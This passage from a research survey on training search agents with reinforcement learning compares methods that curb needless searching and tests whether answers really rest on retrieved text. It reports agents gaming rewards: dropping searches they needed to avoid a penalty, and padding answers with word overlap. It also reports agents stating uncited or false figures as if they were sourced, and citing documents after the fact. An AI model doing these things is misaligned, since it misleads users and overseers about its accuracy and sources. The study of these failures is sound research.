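Kale takes this pattern as a sign that unnecessary retrieval can do harm. The figures don't establish that, because the models chose when to search, and they searched more on questions they found hard. Without search, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered only 36% of the questions on which it later chose to search. A second search usually means the first one failed.

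Comparing answers to the same question with and without search avoids most of this problem. On the 681 questions where Claude Haiku 4.5 searched, 295 answers went from wrong to right and 33 went from right to wrong. The 33 are 14% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory. For GPT-5-mini, 26 of 244 correct answers became wrong, or 11%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two attempts, so searching for something the model already knows makes at most about one in seven correct answers wrong.

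Failing to search can do much more harm. Kale also tested 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' cutoffs, such as who holds an office now. The models skipped the search on 6 to 12.5% of them and got all of those wrong.

Searches also take time. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) introduced AKBE, a training method that reduces needless searches, in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*. With Qwen3-4B, its training steps ran 15% faster on average than those of plain GRPO, even though AKBE adds eight rollouts without search for every question. They also tracked questions that a GRPO-trained model answered correctly at step 20. By step 240, the model searched more on these questions and got some of them wrong after reading misleading passages. Part of that decline was bound to happen, because some of the correct answers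 at step 20 were lucky.

### Charging a fixed price per search

Suppose each search subtracts a penalty c from the model's reward. If the model is right with probability p₀ from memory and p₁ after one search, training in theory favours searching only when p₁ − p₀ is greater than c. With a penalty of 0.05, the model should still search for an obscure fact that it gets right 5% of the time from memory and 55% of the time with a search. It should stop searching for a well-known fact that it gets right 90% of the time either way.

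GRPO upsets this balance because its normalisation magnifies small differences in reward when every answer in a group is right. If all five rollouts get the well-known fact right, four after one search and one from memory, the rollout that didn't search gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5 each, whether the penalty per search is 0.05 or 0.005.

Now suppose that four of the five rollouts search for the obscure fact and two of them find it, while the fifth guesses wrongly. The rewards are 0.95, 0.95, −0.05, −0.05 and 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.48. After normalisation, the average advantage of the rollouts that searched is 0.9 higher than that of the guess. On the well-known fact, the rollout that didn't search was ahead by 2.5. The reward for searching on the obscure fact was nine times as large as the penalty for searching on the well-known one before normalisation,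 but afterwards the penalty is nearly three times as large as the reward. Each pushes the model in the right direction for its own question, but the same weights handle both questions, so a strong penalty for searching on easy questions can also make the model search less on hard ones.

The search penalty does more harm when all five answers in a group are wrong. Under a plain outcome reward, the model learns nothing from such a group. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, a rollout that guessed without searching gets 0 while four that searched once get −0.05, so the guess has an advantage of +2. The model then learns to guess on the questions it can't yet answer.

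Before designing their own method, Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty on searches beyond a set number. The number of searches fell sharply, but accuracy stayed below that of a run with the outcome reward alone, and training collapsed at around step 250. They describe this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Here the model avoided the penalty by giving up searches it needed. A single collapse is weak evidence, since many Search-R1 runs collapse without any penalty. The loss of accuracy as searches fell is more informative.

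Chen and colleagues found a similar loss when they tested OTC-PO, a method whose reward favours correct answers that take fewer tool calls. They compared it with a GRPO version of Search-R1, training both from Qwen3-4B. On the single-hop sets, OTC-PO cut searches from 1.41 to 1.02 per question and left exact match (EM) almost unchanged, at 54.9% against 55.0%. On the multi-hop sets, whose questions need several searches, it cut searches from 3.16 to 2.06 per question, and EM fell from 45.4% to 41.3%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the multi-hop score fell by 2.5 points.

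### How SAAS sets the penalty

SAAS, the method that Tang and colleagues designed in response, charges for a search only after checking what the current model can do without one. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. The model attempts the question eight times, four times with the search tool and four times with a prompt that doesn't offer it.
2. The training program counts the correct answers and puts the question in one of three classes. The question needs no search if at least two of the four attempts without the tool are right. It needs search if none of them is right but at least one attempt with the tool is. Anything else is undetermined.
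3. Each rollout earns the token F1 of its answer. If the answer is fully correct, the program then subtracts a penalty. On a question that needs no search, the penalty is 0.05 for every search. On a question that needs search, it is 0.05 for every search beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer. Undetermined questions carry no penalty.
4. GRPO computes advantages separately for the four rollouts with the tool and the four without it.

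Training has two stages. In the first, the only reward is F1, so the model learns to use the search tool without any pressure to limit its searches. The penalties begin in the second stage, once accuracy on a validation set stops improving.

Penalising searches only when the answer is correct removes the incentive to guess on hard questions. A wrong answer earns the same reward whether or not the model searched, so a group of wrong answers favours neither searching nor answering without a search.

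### One question worked through

Take the fragrance question again, with the reference answer "McComb, Mississippi". Suppose that the four attempts without the tool answer "Houston", "Los Angeles", "Houston" and "New York". None is right. The four attempts with the tool go like this:

| Searches | Answer | F1 | Penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.87 |
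| 3 | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.74 |
| 2 | McComb | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.03 |
| 1 | Louisiana | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.64 |

The question needs search, and two searches are enough. The second rollout is penalized for its third search, but its advantage is only 0.13 lower than the first rollout's, because a wrong answer in the group affects the advantages far more. The same penalty has a much larger effect once the model gets the question right every time. If all four rollouts are correct and make two, two, two and three searches, the rollout with three searches has an advantage of −1.73 and the others each have +0.58.

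Suppose that later in training the model can recall the birthplace, and two of the four attempts without the tool are right. The question now counts as needing no search, so every search lowers the reward by 0.05. Four correct rollouts with two, two, two and three searches get rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85. Their advantages are again +0.58 three times and −1.73, because all four rollouts share the penalty for the first two searches and it cancels out. Whenever all four rollouts with the tool are correct, a question that needs search therefore produces the same updates as one that doesn't. When some are wrong, the 0.05 penalty hardly matters for either kind of question.

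So the distinction between these two classes affects the updates less than it appears to. The model can learn to skip the search only if at least one rollout that had the tool answers without using it. The four attempts without the tool can't teach it this, because they use a different prompt and GRPO compares them only with each other. The parts of the design that change the updates are the exemptions for wrong answers and undetermined questions, and the delay before the penalties start.

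Tests on Qwen2.5-3B support delaying the penalties. When Tang and colleagues applied them from the start, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9% and searches fell from 1.13 to 0.95 per question. They also varied how many times the model must answer a question correctly without the tool before the question is marked as needing no search. Requiring two correct answers gave 45.8% accuracy, while requiring one, three or four gave 43.0 to 43.7%. These gaps are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same Search-R1 recipe, so they are weak evidence about which threshold is best.

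### What SAAS gained and lost

Tang and colleagues compared SAAS with Search-R1, HiPRAG, and GRPO trained on F1 alone. HiPRAG adds rewards for individual steps and penalises unnecessary searches. It counts a search as unnecessary if the model's own answer to the query agrees with the retrieved passages. The table shows average accuracy over the seven question sets, judged by GPT-4, and the average number of searches per question. The last column gives the share of questions answerable from memory on which the 7B agent searched anyway.

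| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B searches | 7B accuracy | 7B searches | 7B unnecessary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100% |
| GRPO, F1 only | 46.5% | 2.26 | 50.2% | 2.94 | 100% |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |

SAAS was more accurate than Search-R1 at both model sizes and searched less. At 7B, HiPRAG was 1.1 points more accurate than SAAS but searched more than twice as often. At 3B, it was 2.2 points less accurate. Much of HiPRAG's strength came from NQ, one of the two training sets, where its 7B agent scored 56.0% against 47.8% for SAAS. Although HiPRAG rewards individual steps, it still searched on every question that the model could have answered from memory.

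GRPO with F1 alone is the fairest comparison, because it differs from SAAS mainly in having no search penalty. SAAS halved the number of searches at 3B for a loss of 0.7 points, and cut it by two thirds at 7B for a loss of 1.5 points. With Qwen3-4B, searches fell from 2.21 to 1.25 and accuracy from 53.6% to 52.8%. Tang and colleagues conclude that SAAS reduces over-search without compromising accuracy, but accuracy fell more on harder questions. At 7B, SAAS lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, while its scores on the three single-hop sets changed by at most 0.6 points. OTC-PO did similar but greater damage. The Qwen3-4B agent, however, gained 3.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

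The reduction in searches is much larger than the loss in accuracy. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much a search costs and how serious a wrong answer is. SAAS's 7B agent still searched on 46% of the questions it could have answered without searching, and its 3B agent on 61%.

### Why fixed labels go out of date

Labels that mark which questions need a search can go out of date during training. In Tang and colleagues' preliminary run, the model could answer 12.7% of questions from memory at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300. If a researcher had labelled every question at step 100 and kept the labels, at least one in eight of the questions still labelled as needing a search at step 300 would have been answerable from memory.

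Labels taken from a finished model err in the opposite direction, marking questions as answerable that the model can't answer until late in training, so they penalise searches it still needs. Chen and colleagues tested this with AKBE, which normally rechecks the model at every step. With labels from a model that had already finished GRPO training, the Qwen3-4B agent made 2.45 searches per multi-hop question instead of 2.60, and its EM was 45.8% instead of 46.8%. The Qwen2.5-7B agent also searched less and scored a point lower. The drops in searches and scores are in the expected direction, though a one-point difference in score could be noise.

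The SAAS result is more puzzling. With labels from the untrained 3B model, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%, as Tang and colleagues expected. But labels from a weaker model should allow too many searches, and this version searched slightly less, 1.07 times per question instead of 1.13. Outdated labels may have hurt accuracy in some other way, or part of the three-point gap may be variation between runs.

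AKBE's training records show that the boundary moves. Between the first 40 steps and steps 201 to 240, the share of multi-hop questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong both with and without search fell by 5.8 percentage points, and the share it got right both ways rose by 4.2.

Some researchers avoid labels by removing questions the model can already answer. Li and colleagues report that the training set for DeepResearcher, an agent trained on the live web, excludes any question that the base model gets right within ten attempts. This keeps the training questions hard, but it also removes the examples that could teach a model when a search is unnecessary. As training goes on, the model will also become able to answer some of the remaining questions from memory.

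### Other ways to tell what a model knows

Each of these methods requires some sign that the model could have answered without searching. They differ in what counts as one and how they use it.

| Method | Sign that the model knows | When training checks it | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAAS | At least two of four attempts without search are right | Every step | Charges correct rollouts for searches |
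| AKBE | At least one of eight attempts without search is right | Every step | Adds a loss that imitates a chosen rollout |
| IKEA | A correct answer with few or no searches | Every rollout | Shrinks a bonus with each search |
| R1-Searcher++ | A correct answer with fewer searches than other rollouts | Every step | Pays a bonus to the most economical rollout |
| HiPRAG | The model's own answer to a query agrees with the passages | Every search | Adds rewards for individual steps |
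| β-GRPO | High probability for every token of a search query | Every rollout | Withholds the reward below a threshold |
| KbSD | The base model is right in at least 60% of samples | Before training | Gives hints to a teacher copy of the model |

IKEA and R1-Searcher++ use rollouts that succeed with little searching to infer what the model can recall, rather than testing it with search turned off. In the IKEA reward formula that Lin and colleagues reproduce, a correct answer earns a bonus of b(1 − n/N), where n is the number of searches and N is the maximum allowed. A correct answer from memory earns the full bonus b, and each search reduces it by b/N.

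IKEA gives no bonus for a wrong answer without a search and a separate amount for a wrong answer after a search. If that amount is positive, wrong rollouts that searched get a higher reward than wrong rollouts that didn't, which reverses the incentive to guess that a uniform penalty for searching creates. According to Li and colleagues, IKEA also trains on a balanced mix of questions that the model can and can't answer from memory. Someone has to sort these questions beforehand, so the mix can go out of date just as fixed labels can, although the bonus doesn't depend on the sorting.

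R1-Searcher++, Song and colleagues' successor to R1-Searcher, gives a bonus to the correct rollout with the fewest searches. The bonus is twice the variance of the rollouts' search counts, up to a cap. If five correct rollouts make 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 searches, the variance is 0.4, so the first rollout gets an extra 0.8. If all five make two searches, the bonus is zero. The idea is that when search counts vary widely, some of the searches were probably unnecessary.

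R1-Searcher++ uses Reinforce++, which normalises advantages over the whole batch of questions, so the size of the bonus matters more than it would under GRPO. A bonus of 0.8 counts nearly as much as a correct answer, which earns 1, while a penalty of 0.05 would have little effect. Under GRPO, which normalises within each question's group of answers, either would determine the advantages in a group where every answer was right.

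R1-Searcher++, trained from Qwen2.5-7B and later published as *Smart-Searcher*, made 42.9% fewer searches than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The bonus may not account for the whole reduction, because Song and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples that mixed recall with searching, and during reinforcement learning they also trained it to memorise what it had retrieved.

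Neither method can teach a model to stop searching on a question where every rollout searches equally often. Outcome rewards tend to produce that situation, which may be why Song and colleagues began with examples of recall.

In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the model's own probabilities to judge whether it needed to search. They first tested two 7B agents on the four multi-hop sets, asking each to answer its search queries from memory and from what it had already read. They found that 20.2% of R1-Searcher's searches and 27.7% of Search-R1's were unnecessary. The agents also searched too little, since 63% of the steps in which R1-Searcher did not search were wrong, as were 34% of those for Search-R1.

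β-GRPO measures a model's confidence by the probability of the least likely token in its search queries. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 only if that probability is above 0.4 or the model didn't search. Training Qwen2.5-3B this way, starting from a version already trained with Search-R1, raised average EM to 0.344, compared with 0.309 for continued training with the ordinary reward. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 did almost as well as 0.4.

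β-GRPO did little to reduce searching. Unnecessary searches fell only from 21.1% to 19.9% of search steps, while errors in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. This fits what the method measures, since the probability of a query's words is evidence about how sure the model is of the query, and not about whether it knows the answer. In the example that Wu and colleagues give, the query simply copies the question about a Brazilian football club, and its confidence is 0.99. Copying is an easy way to pass the threshold.

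Asking a model how confident it is gives a more direct measure, but its stated confidence can become less accurate when it can search. The four commercial models Kale tested stated their confidence with each answer. With search off, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was fairly small, at 0.08 to 0.14. With search available, the gap grew to 0.17 to 0.27 because the models became overconfident. A training signal based on stated confidence would therefore have to collect it before the model had access to search.

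β-GRPO also failed when Wu and colleagues trained a model from scratch, because the model never learned to search effectively. That agrees with the SAAS result without the first stage. FrugalRAG, which Li and colleagues describe, follows the same order. It first fine-tunes a model to explore widely, and only then uses GRPO to teach it when to stop.

**Paired attempts without a penalty.** AKBE resembles SAAS in comparing attempts with and without search, but it leaves the reward alone. Chen and colleagues instead pick one correct rollout per question and add a small loss that trains the model to imitate it. The choice depends on which attempts succeeded:

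- If only attempts with search are right, they pick the correct rollout with the fewest searches.
- If both kinds are right, they pick a correct rollout without search.
- If only attempts without search are right, they also pick one of those, on the grounds that searching misled the model.
- If nothing is right, they add no loss, and GRPO works as usual.

Because the extra loss is separate from the reward, GRPO's normalisation can't inflate it. The researchers set its weight themselves, and with Qwen3-4B a weight of 0.05 worked best, while EM fell steeply at weights above 0.2.

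AKBE accepts much weaker evidence than SAAS that a model knows an answer. If a model gets a question right from memory 10% of the time, it has a 57% chance of meeting AKBE's threshold of at least one success in eight attempts, but only a 5% chance of meeting SAAS's threshold of at least two in four. AKBE may therefore train the model to imitate a lucky guess. The rollouts it picks on questions that need search seem to limit this. When Chen and colleagues left those rollouts out, the model searched less, 2.15 times per multi-hop question, and EM fell to 43.6%, below the 45.4% of plain GRPO.

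With all three kinds of example, AKBE was more accurate than plain GRPO and searched less. For Qwen3-4B, average EM over the seven sets rose by 1.85 points, and searches fell by 18% on both multi-hop and single-hop questions. The EM gain is partly due to Bamboogle, where a rise of 4.8 points amounts to six questions, and without that set the average gain is about 1.4 points. The 7B agent averaged 1.00 searches on single-hop questions, which suggests that it still searched once for nearly every question and cut only repeated searches. SAAS cut searches by much more but lost accuracy.

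**Hints for a teacher.** In *KbSD*, Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026) argue that a penalty comes too late to help much, because it marks a rollout as bad without showing how the model should have reasoned. They sample answers from the untrained model without retrieval and count a question as known if at least 60% are correct. They also score how well the retrieved passages support an answer. These two measures determine whether the model should combine its memory with the passages, use just one of these two sources, or decline to answer.

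A copy of the model, called the teacher, then reads the question along with a hint that contains these measurements and the recommended behaviour. The student has the same weights but gets no hint. While GRPO trains the student on rewards, it also learns to match the teacher's output token by token, so it gets guidance on every token, including those in which it decides whether to search.

Feng and colleagues report large gains for Qwen2.5 on nine question sets, but their measure doesn't isolate the decision to search. Their unreliability rate is 100% minus the F1 score and the share of questions the model declined to answer, so a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. At 7B, the rate was 41.2%, compared with 58.0% for an earlier method that used the same four behaviours but only rewards. Their labels come from the untrained model, so they have the weakness that Tang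 and colleagues identified.

One of their examples shows that needless searching remains a problem. The question described HMAS *Platypus* as a depot ship of the Royal Australian Navy and asked which organisation operated the submarine HMAS *AE1*. The answer was the Royal Australian Navy, which the question had already named, but the trained agent searched ten times before giving it.

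## Whether the answer rests on the text the model retrieved

The agent that searched ten times for the operator of HMAS *AE1* ended with an answer that was already in the question, so the retrieved text did not determine its answer. Accuracy does not show whether an answer came from retrieved text, because an agent can answer correctly without searching, without retrieving a passage that contains the answer, or without using such a passage when it retrieves one.

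### Two agents with the same score

Verma's (2026) guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* describes two versions of a search agent with the same exact-match (EM) score. One searched and answered from what it found, while the other ignored the search tool and answered from memory.

Suppose two agents each search on 100 questions, and the search engine returns a passage containing the answer for 60 of them. The first agent relies on the passages and answers 50 questions correctly. The second ignores the passages and answers 50 correctly from memory. Both score 0.50, so they would earn the same reward in training. If the questions were instead about events after the agents' training data ends, and the search engine still found 60 of the answers, the first agent would score about 0.50 again and the second close to zero.

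### Testing where an answer came from

Researchers test reliance on retrieval by asking the question again without search, checking whether the answer's words occur in the passages, having another model judge whether the passages support the reasoning, or deleting or changing the passages. The table lists what each test would ideally show for three agents on the Curious fragrance question. All three retrieve the passage that gives Britney Spears's birthplace and answer "McComb, Mississippi".

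| Test | Did not know the answer and read it | Knew the answer and ignored the passage | Knew the answer but follows the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again without search | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Look for the answer in the passage | Present | Present | Present |
| Ask a judge whether the passage supports the answer | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Delete the passages | Answer changes | Answer stays | Answer stays |
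| Replace McComb with another town | Answer changes | Answer stays | Answer changes |

Changing the passage is the only test that distinguishes an agent that ignores it from one that knows the answer but follows the passage anyway. In practice, none of the tests distinguishes agents this clearly.

A closed-book retest shows what a model could have done without searching, which may differ from what it did. It can also underestimate what the model knows. Calderon and colleagues found that large models recall more of the facts they have encoded when they can reason first, so a model that fails a quick retest may still have remembered the answer during a long rollout. The result also depends on how answers are marked. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) based part of the training reward in *Search-G1* on closed-book retests of Qwen2.5 models. They accepted any output that contained the reference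 answer, which they note makes the model look more knowledgeable than exact match would.

Word overlap is easy to compute but also easy to exploit. Verma trained a search agent with a reward that added the overlap between answer and passages to the F1 score and subtracted penalties for wasteful searching. Between steps 500 and 1,000, average EM on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%, while the overlap measure reached about 88%. The agent had learned to write answers that resembled its passages, whether or not they were correct. The size of the fall is uncertain, because Verma also found that small test samples had distorted other scores in the project. Verma then multiplied the extra terms by a factor that rises from zero when the answer's F1 is zero to 0.73 for a perfect answer, so overlap increased the reward only when the answer was at least partly right.

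A judge can recognise support in different words, but it still only compares one text with another. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that agrees. The model may have got the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and then looked for a document to match, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues define a citation as faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. They found that up to 57% of citations were not faithful.

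Deleting the passages tests for that causal effect, but the result depends on what remains. Cheng and colleagues keep the question, the queries and the model's reasoning. If the reasoning already says that Spears was born in McComb, the model can copy the answer from there, and the passage will seem not to have mattered. Deleting text can also affect the model for reasons unrelated to the missing facts. *IG-Search* scores each search by comparing the retrieved passages with a substitute. Agents averaged 0.430 EM when the substitute was random passages and 0.403 when it was empty, which the paper attributes to the difference in length.

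Some passages matter without containing the answer, like the perfume article in the fragrance question. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) measures a document's effect by deleting it and replaying the rest of the rollout from that point. Across 23,322 documents that an agent read while answering 1,000 HotpotQA questions, this effect had almost no rank correlation (−0.026) with the document's usefulness on its own. Checking only whether the passages contain the answer would miss the first step of many multi-hop questions.

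A change in the answer is not always a good sign either. A model that takes the wrong town from a passage is relying on retrieval, but its answer is wrong. A model may also change its answer because of text unrelated to the question. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) reports that rewarding sensitivity to any retrieved text can reinforce dependence on unhelpful passages and lower accuracy. It therefore measures how much more a model depends on passages that support the answer than on those that don't.

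### Judging each step of a rollout

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, divide a rollout into three links and score each one:

- Think-search faithfulness is whether the model's reasoning gives a good motive for the query that follows it.
- Information-think faithfulness is whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the passages. A judge marks reasoning that ignores them, contradicts them or adds unsupported claims as unfaithful.
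- Think-answer faithfulness is whether the last block of reasoning supports the final answer.

They applied these measures to published 7B agents. For the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two links, and a string test checked whether the answer appeared in the last block of reasoning.

| Agent | Dataset | EM | Think-search | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | NQ | 0.480 | 0.935 | 0.685 | 0.808 |
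| Search-R1 | HotpotQA | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | NQ | 0.488 | 0.906 | 0.241 | 0.032 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | HotpotQA | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch | NQ | 0.396 | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.877 |
| ReSearch | HotpotQA | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |

Search-R1's queries usually followed from its reasoning, but nearly a third of its reasoning on NQ and more than two fifths on HotpotQA did not properly use the retrieved passages. The version trained with a format reward was slightly more accurate but far less faithful. Zhou and colleagues read its rollouts and found that it often issued the next query without discussing the passages it had just retrieved, until it ran out of searches and had to answer.

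That version could have copied the answer from the passages, which were still in its context, without writing any reasoning about it, so its near-zero think-answer score does not show that it answered from memory. These measures test whether a reader can follow the written reasoning from question to answer, not whether the passages determined the answer.

Zhou and colleagues then rewarded faithfulness during training, with a method called VERITAS. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO under Search-R1's settings and added 0.05 to the EM reward when the reasoning made proper use of the passages. A 14B model, which they had trained on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded the reasoning. Over the seven question sets, average information-think faithfulness rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and average EM from 0.431 to 0.447.

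The faithfulness gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the same grader supplied the reward and scored the trained agents. The grader's scores matched one researcher's on 91 of 100 examples, but training may lead an agent to the cases where the grader errs. The EM gain is also small. Three runs with the new reward scored between 0.442 and 0.446, so the result is repeatable, but independent runs of the original Search-R1 recipe have differed by nearly three points.

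Zhou and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning led to more accurate answers, but their results for individual datasets do not fit this conclusion well. On NQ, faithfulness rose by 17 points and EM by 0.4, while on 2WikiMultiHopQA, faithfulness rose by half a point and EM by 4.2. When they applied the faithfulness reward from the first step instead of phasing it in after the first pass through the data, faithfulness reached 0.766, but EM was only 0.433. The reward did improve measured faithfulness, with little or no loss of accuracy.

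### Retrieving evidence and answering from memory

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) compared an outcome reward with one that also depends on evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 38,000 rollouts with correct answers and well-supported claims, then trained it with GRPO to answer medical exam questions. The agent searches clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and research paper abstracts. Before answering, it writes a summary in which every claim should cite a retrieved text.

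GPT-5.5 checked these claims for 800 questions. It counted a claim as fabricated if no citation supported it, even if the claim was true and came from the model's memory. The researchers also reran the same questions with passages retrieved for unrelated questions, and then with no passages.

| Training | Accuracy | Fabricated claims | Accuracy, unrelated passages | Accuracy, no passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
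| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Outcome reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Outcome reward gated on evidence | 75.1% | 4.7% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

The last two agents are a real example of a pair like the invented one. Their accuracy is almost equal, but with unrelated passages it falls by 5.2 points for the agent trained on outcomes and by 16.6 points for the agent trained on evidence. These losses are approximate because the first column gives averages for the full test sets, while the last two columns come from the 800 questions. The 11-point gap between the two agents on unrelated passages is a direct comparison, since both scores come from the 800 questions.

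Training with an outcome reward raised the agent's accuracy by 5 points with its retrieved passages and by 10 points without them. Most of what it learned was therefore useful without evidence. After training, the agent depended on the passages much less than the fine-tuned model it started from. It still lost a few points without them, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that it retrieves evidence it does not use is slightly too strong. Fabricated claims also rose in a 14B model, from 15.2% to 30.5%.

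In one of their cases, an agent gave a correct answer with a false reason. The question was about the best first treatment for a man with newly diagnosed diabetes who had already had a heart attack. Both agents correctly chose metformin with empagliflozin. The agent trained on outcomes found one guideline, then stated without a source that empagliflozin had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The true figure was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The other agent looked up the trial and reported the 38% correctly.

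The gated reward pays for a correct answer only if every claim in the summary has a citation that supports it:

R = a·g + 0.2v + 0.5f − 0.1c

Here a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A small model estimates how strongly the cited texts support each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate g is 1 and f is the average score. Otherwise, g is 0 and f is −0.5. The variable v is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and c is the number of searches divided by eight, capped at 1.

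Suppose three rollouts each make three searches, all relevant. A correct answer with an average support of 0.9 earns 1 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.04 = 1.61. A correct answer with one unsupported claim earns 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.04 = −0.09. A wrong answer with an average support of 0.9 earns 0.61. The reward therefore ranks a well-supported wrong answer above a correct one with a single unsupported claim. Verma's gate does the opposite by rewarding good use of evidence only when the answer is right. The better order depends on whether a reader will check the claims. In this experiment, the gate did not reduce accuracy, and removing it while keeping the other terms raised fabricated claims from 4.7% to 12.8%.

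### Making the model name its source

In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to declare the source of its answer. Each query the agent writes goes to the retriever and also to the same model in a fresh context, without the reasoning so far, where the model writes what it recalls. The agent then sees both the retrieved passages and the recalled text, and declares which its answer comes from. It earns an extra reward if the answer matches the declared source.

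They trained Qwen2.5 models on NQ and HotpotQA with GRPO and asked GPT-5.6-Sol whether each rollout's reasoning or answer depended on facts in the supplied information. For the 3B model, the share of rollouts that failed this test was as follows:

| Training | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7.57% | 24.14% | 16.08% |
| Both sources shown, no reward for matching | 2.75% | 10.79% | 6.75% |
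| SOAR | 1.34% | 6.92% | 4.05% |

Average EM over the seven sets rose from 0.372 to 0.414 at 3B and from 0.415 to 0.448 at 7B. Most of the fall in unsupported rollouts came from showing the agent both sources, before any reward for matching was added. Some of that fall may follow from the set-up, because the agent sees its own recollection next to the passages, and an answer copied from that recollection would count as supported if the judge reads both. The label also tells us little when the two sources agree. If the passages and the recalled text both say McComb, the agent earns the extra reward whichever source it declares.

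In studies of Search-R1, Zhou and colleagues found unfaithful use of passages in 31.5% of the reasoning they judged on NQ, and Huang and colleagues found that 16% of rollouts were unsupported. Chen and colleagues found that 25.2% of claims were fabricated when they tested the agent on medical questions, which it had not been trained on. The studies count different things and use models of different sizes, so the differences between these figures don't show a trend or a disagreement.

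### Large agents with their tools removed

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) ran closed-book tests on much larger agents that were current in May 2026. It counted a question as passed if any of a model's four attempts was right. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take long browsing to answer, MiniMax M2.5 passed 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them, so its score without tools was about three fifths of its score with them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 20.4% without tools and 69.8% with them, a ratio of less than a third. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, Seed 2.0 passed 50.2% without tools and only 8 points more with them.

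These results do not prove that the models had memorised the questions. A model with broad knowledge can combine the clues in a question it has never seen and reach a plausible answer, and four attempts give it more chances to guess right. The results also do not show that a model that can answer from memory does so when it has a search tool.

The paper offers more direct evidence by tracing where the key information in each query first appeared, using a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents. For every model, this information came from the model's own reasoning, not a retrieved document, in more than half of the queries. When a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The paper concludes that the agents mostly use search to confirm their own guesses. But a query that begins in the model's reasoning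 may still be a sensible inference from the question, so the share of such queries overstates reliance on memory.

In a further test, the researchers removed every supporting document but left the search tool working. The average pass rate fell to 6.2%, below the 26.1% that the same models achieved without any tools. The drop counts against the simplest version of this account, in which the models answer from memory whatever they read, because their pass rate would then have stayed near 26%. The unhelpful results must have led the models away from correct guesses or stopped them from offering those guesses. The models depended on the search results, but mostly to confirm their guesses.

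The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on them. With tools, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, averaged over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of a BrowseComp sample, which suggests that the answers to the new questions are not harder to find.

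Memory probably explains part of the drop but not all of it. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 had scored about 21 points higher than GLM 5.1, so if memory explained the whole drop, MiniMax M2.5 should have lost more on the new questions. It lost 32.4 points, while GLM 5.1 lost 34.1. New and obscure facts may also be harder for these agents to find than older, well-known ones, even if people find both equally well. The companies behind these models combine many kinds of training, so the results cannot show what outcome rewards contributed.

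### Whether a correct answer from memory is a fault

A person who asks where Britney Spears was born wants the right town, and answering from memory is faster and uses fewer resources than searching. It also helps when retrieval fails. In the medical experiment, the agent trained on outcomes scored 67.8% without passages, while the agent trained to rely on evidence scored 54.6%. If a search tool often fails and the questions are familiar, the agent that answers without evidence is the better choice.

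This defence justifies the answer but not the sources presented with it. A doctor who reads that a trial found a 38% reduction in cardiovascular events will assume that the agent looked up the figure. If it came from the model's memory, the search makes the claim look better supported than it is, and the doctor cannot check it. The defence also assumes that the model can distinguish what it remembers correctly from what it doesn't. In Huang and colleagues' test of Search-R1, unsupported rollouts were three times as common among wrong answers as among correct ones. Wrong answers come disproportionately from hard questions, so this does not prove that ignoring the evidence caused the errors. But an agent that ignores the evidence cannot use it to correct a wrong memory.

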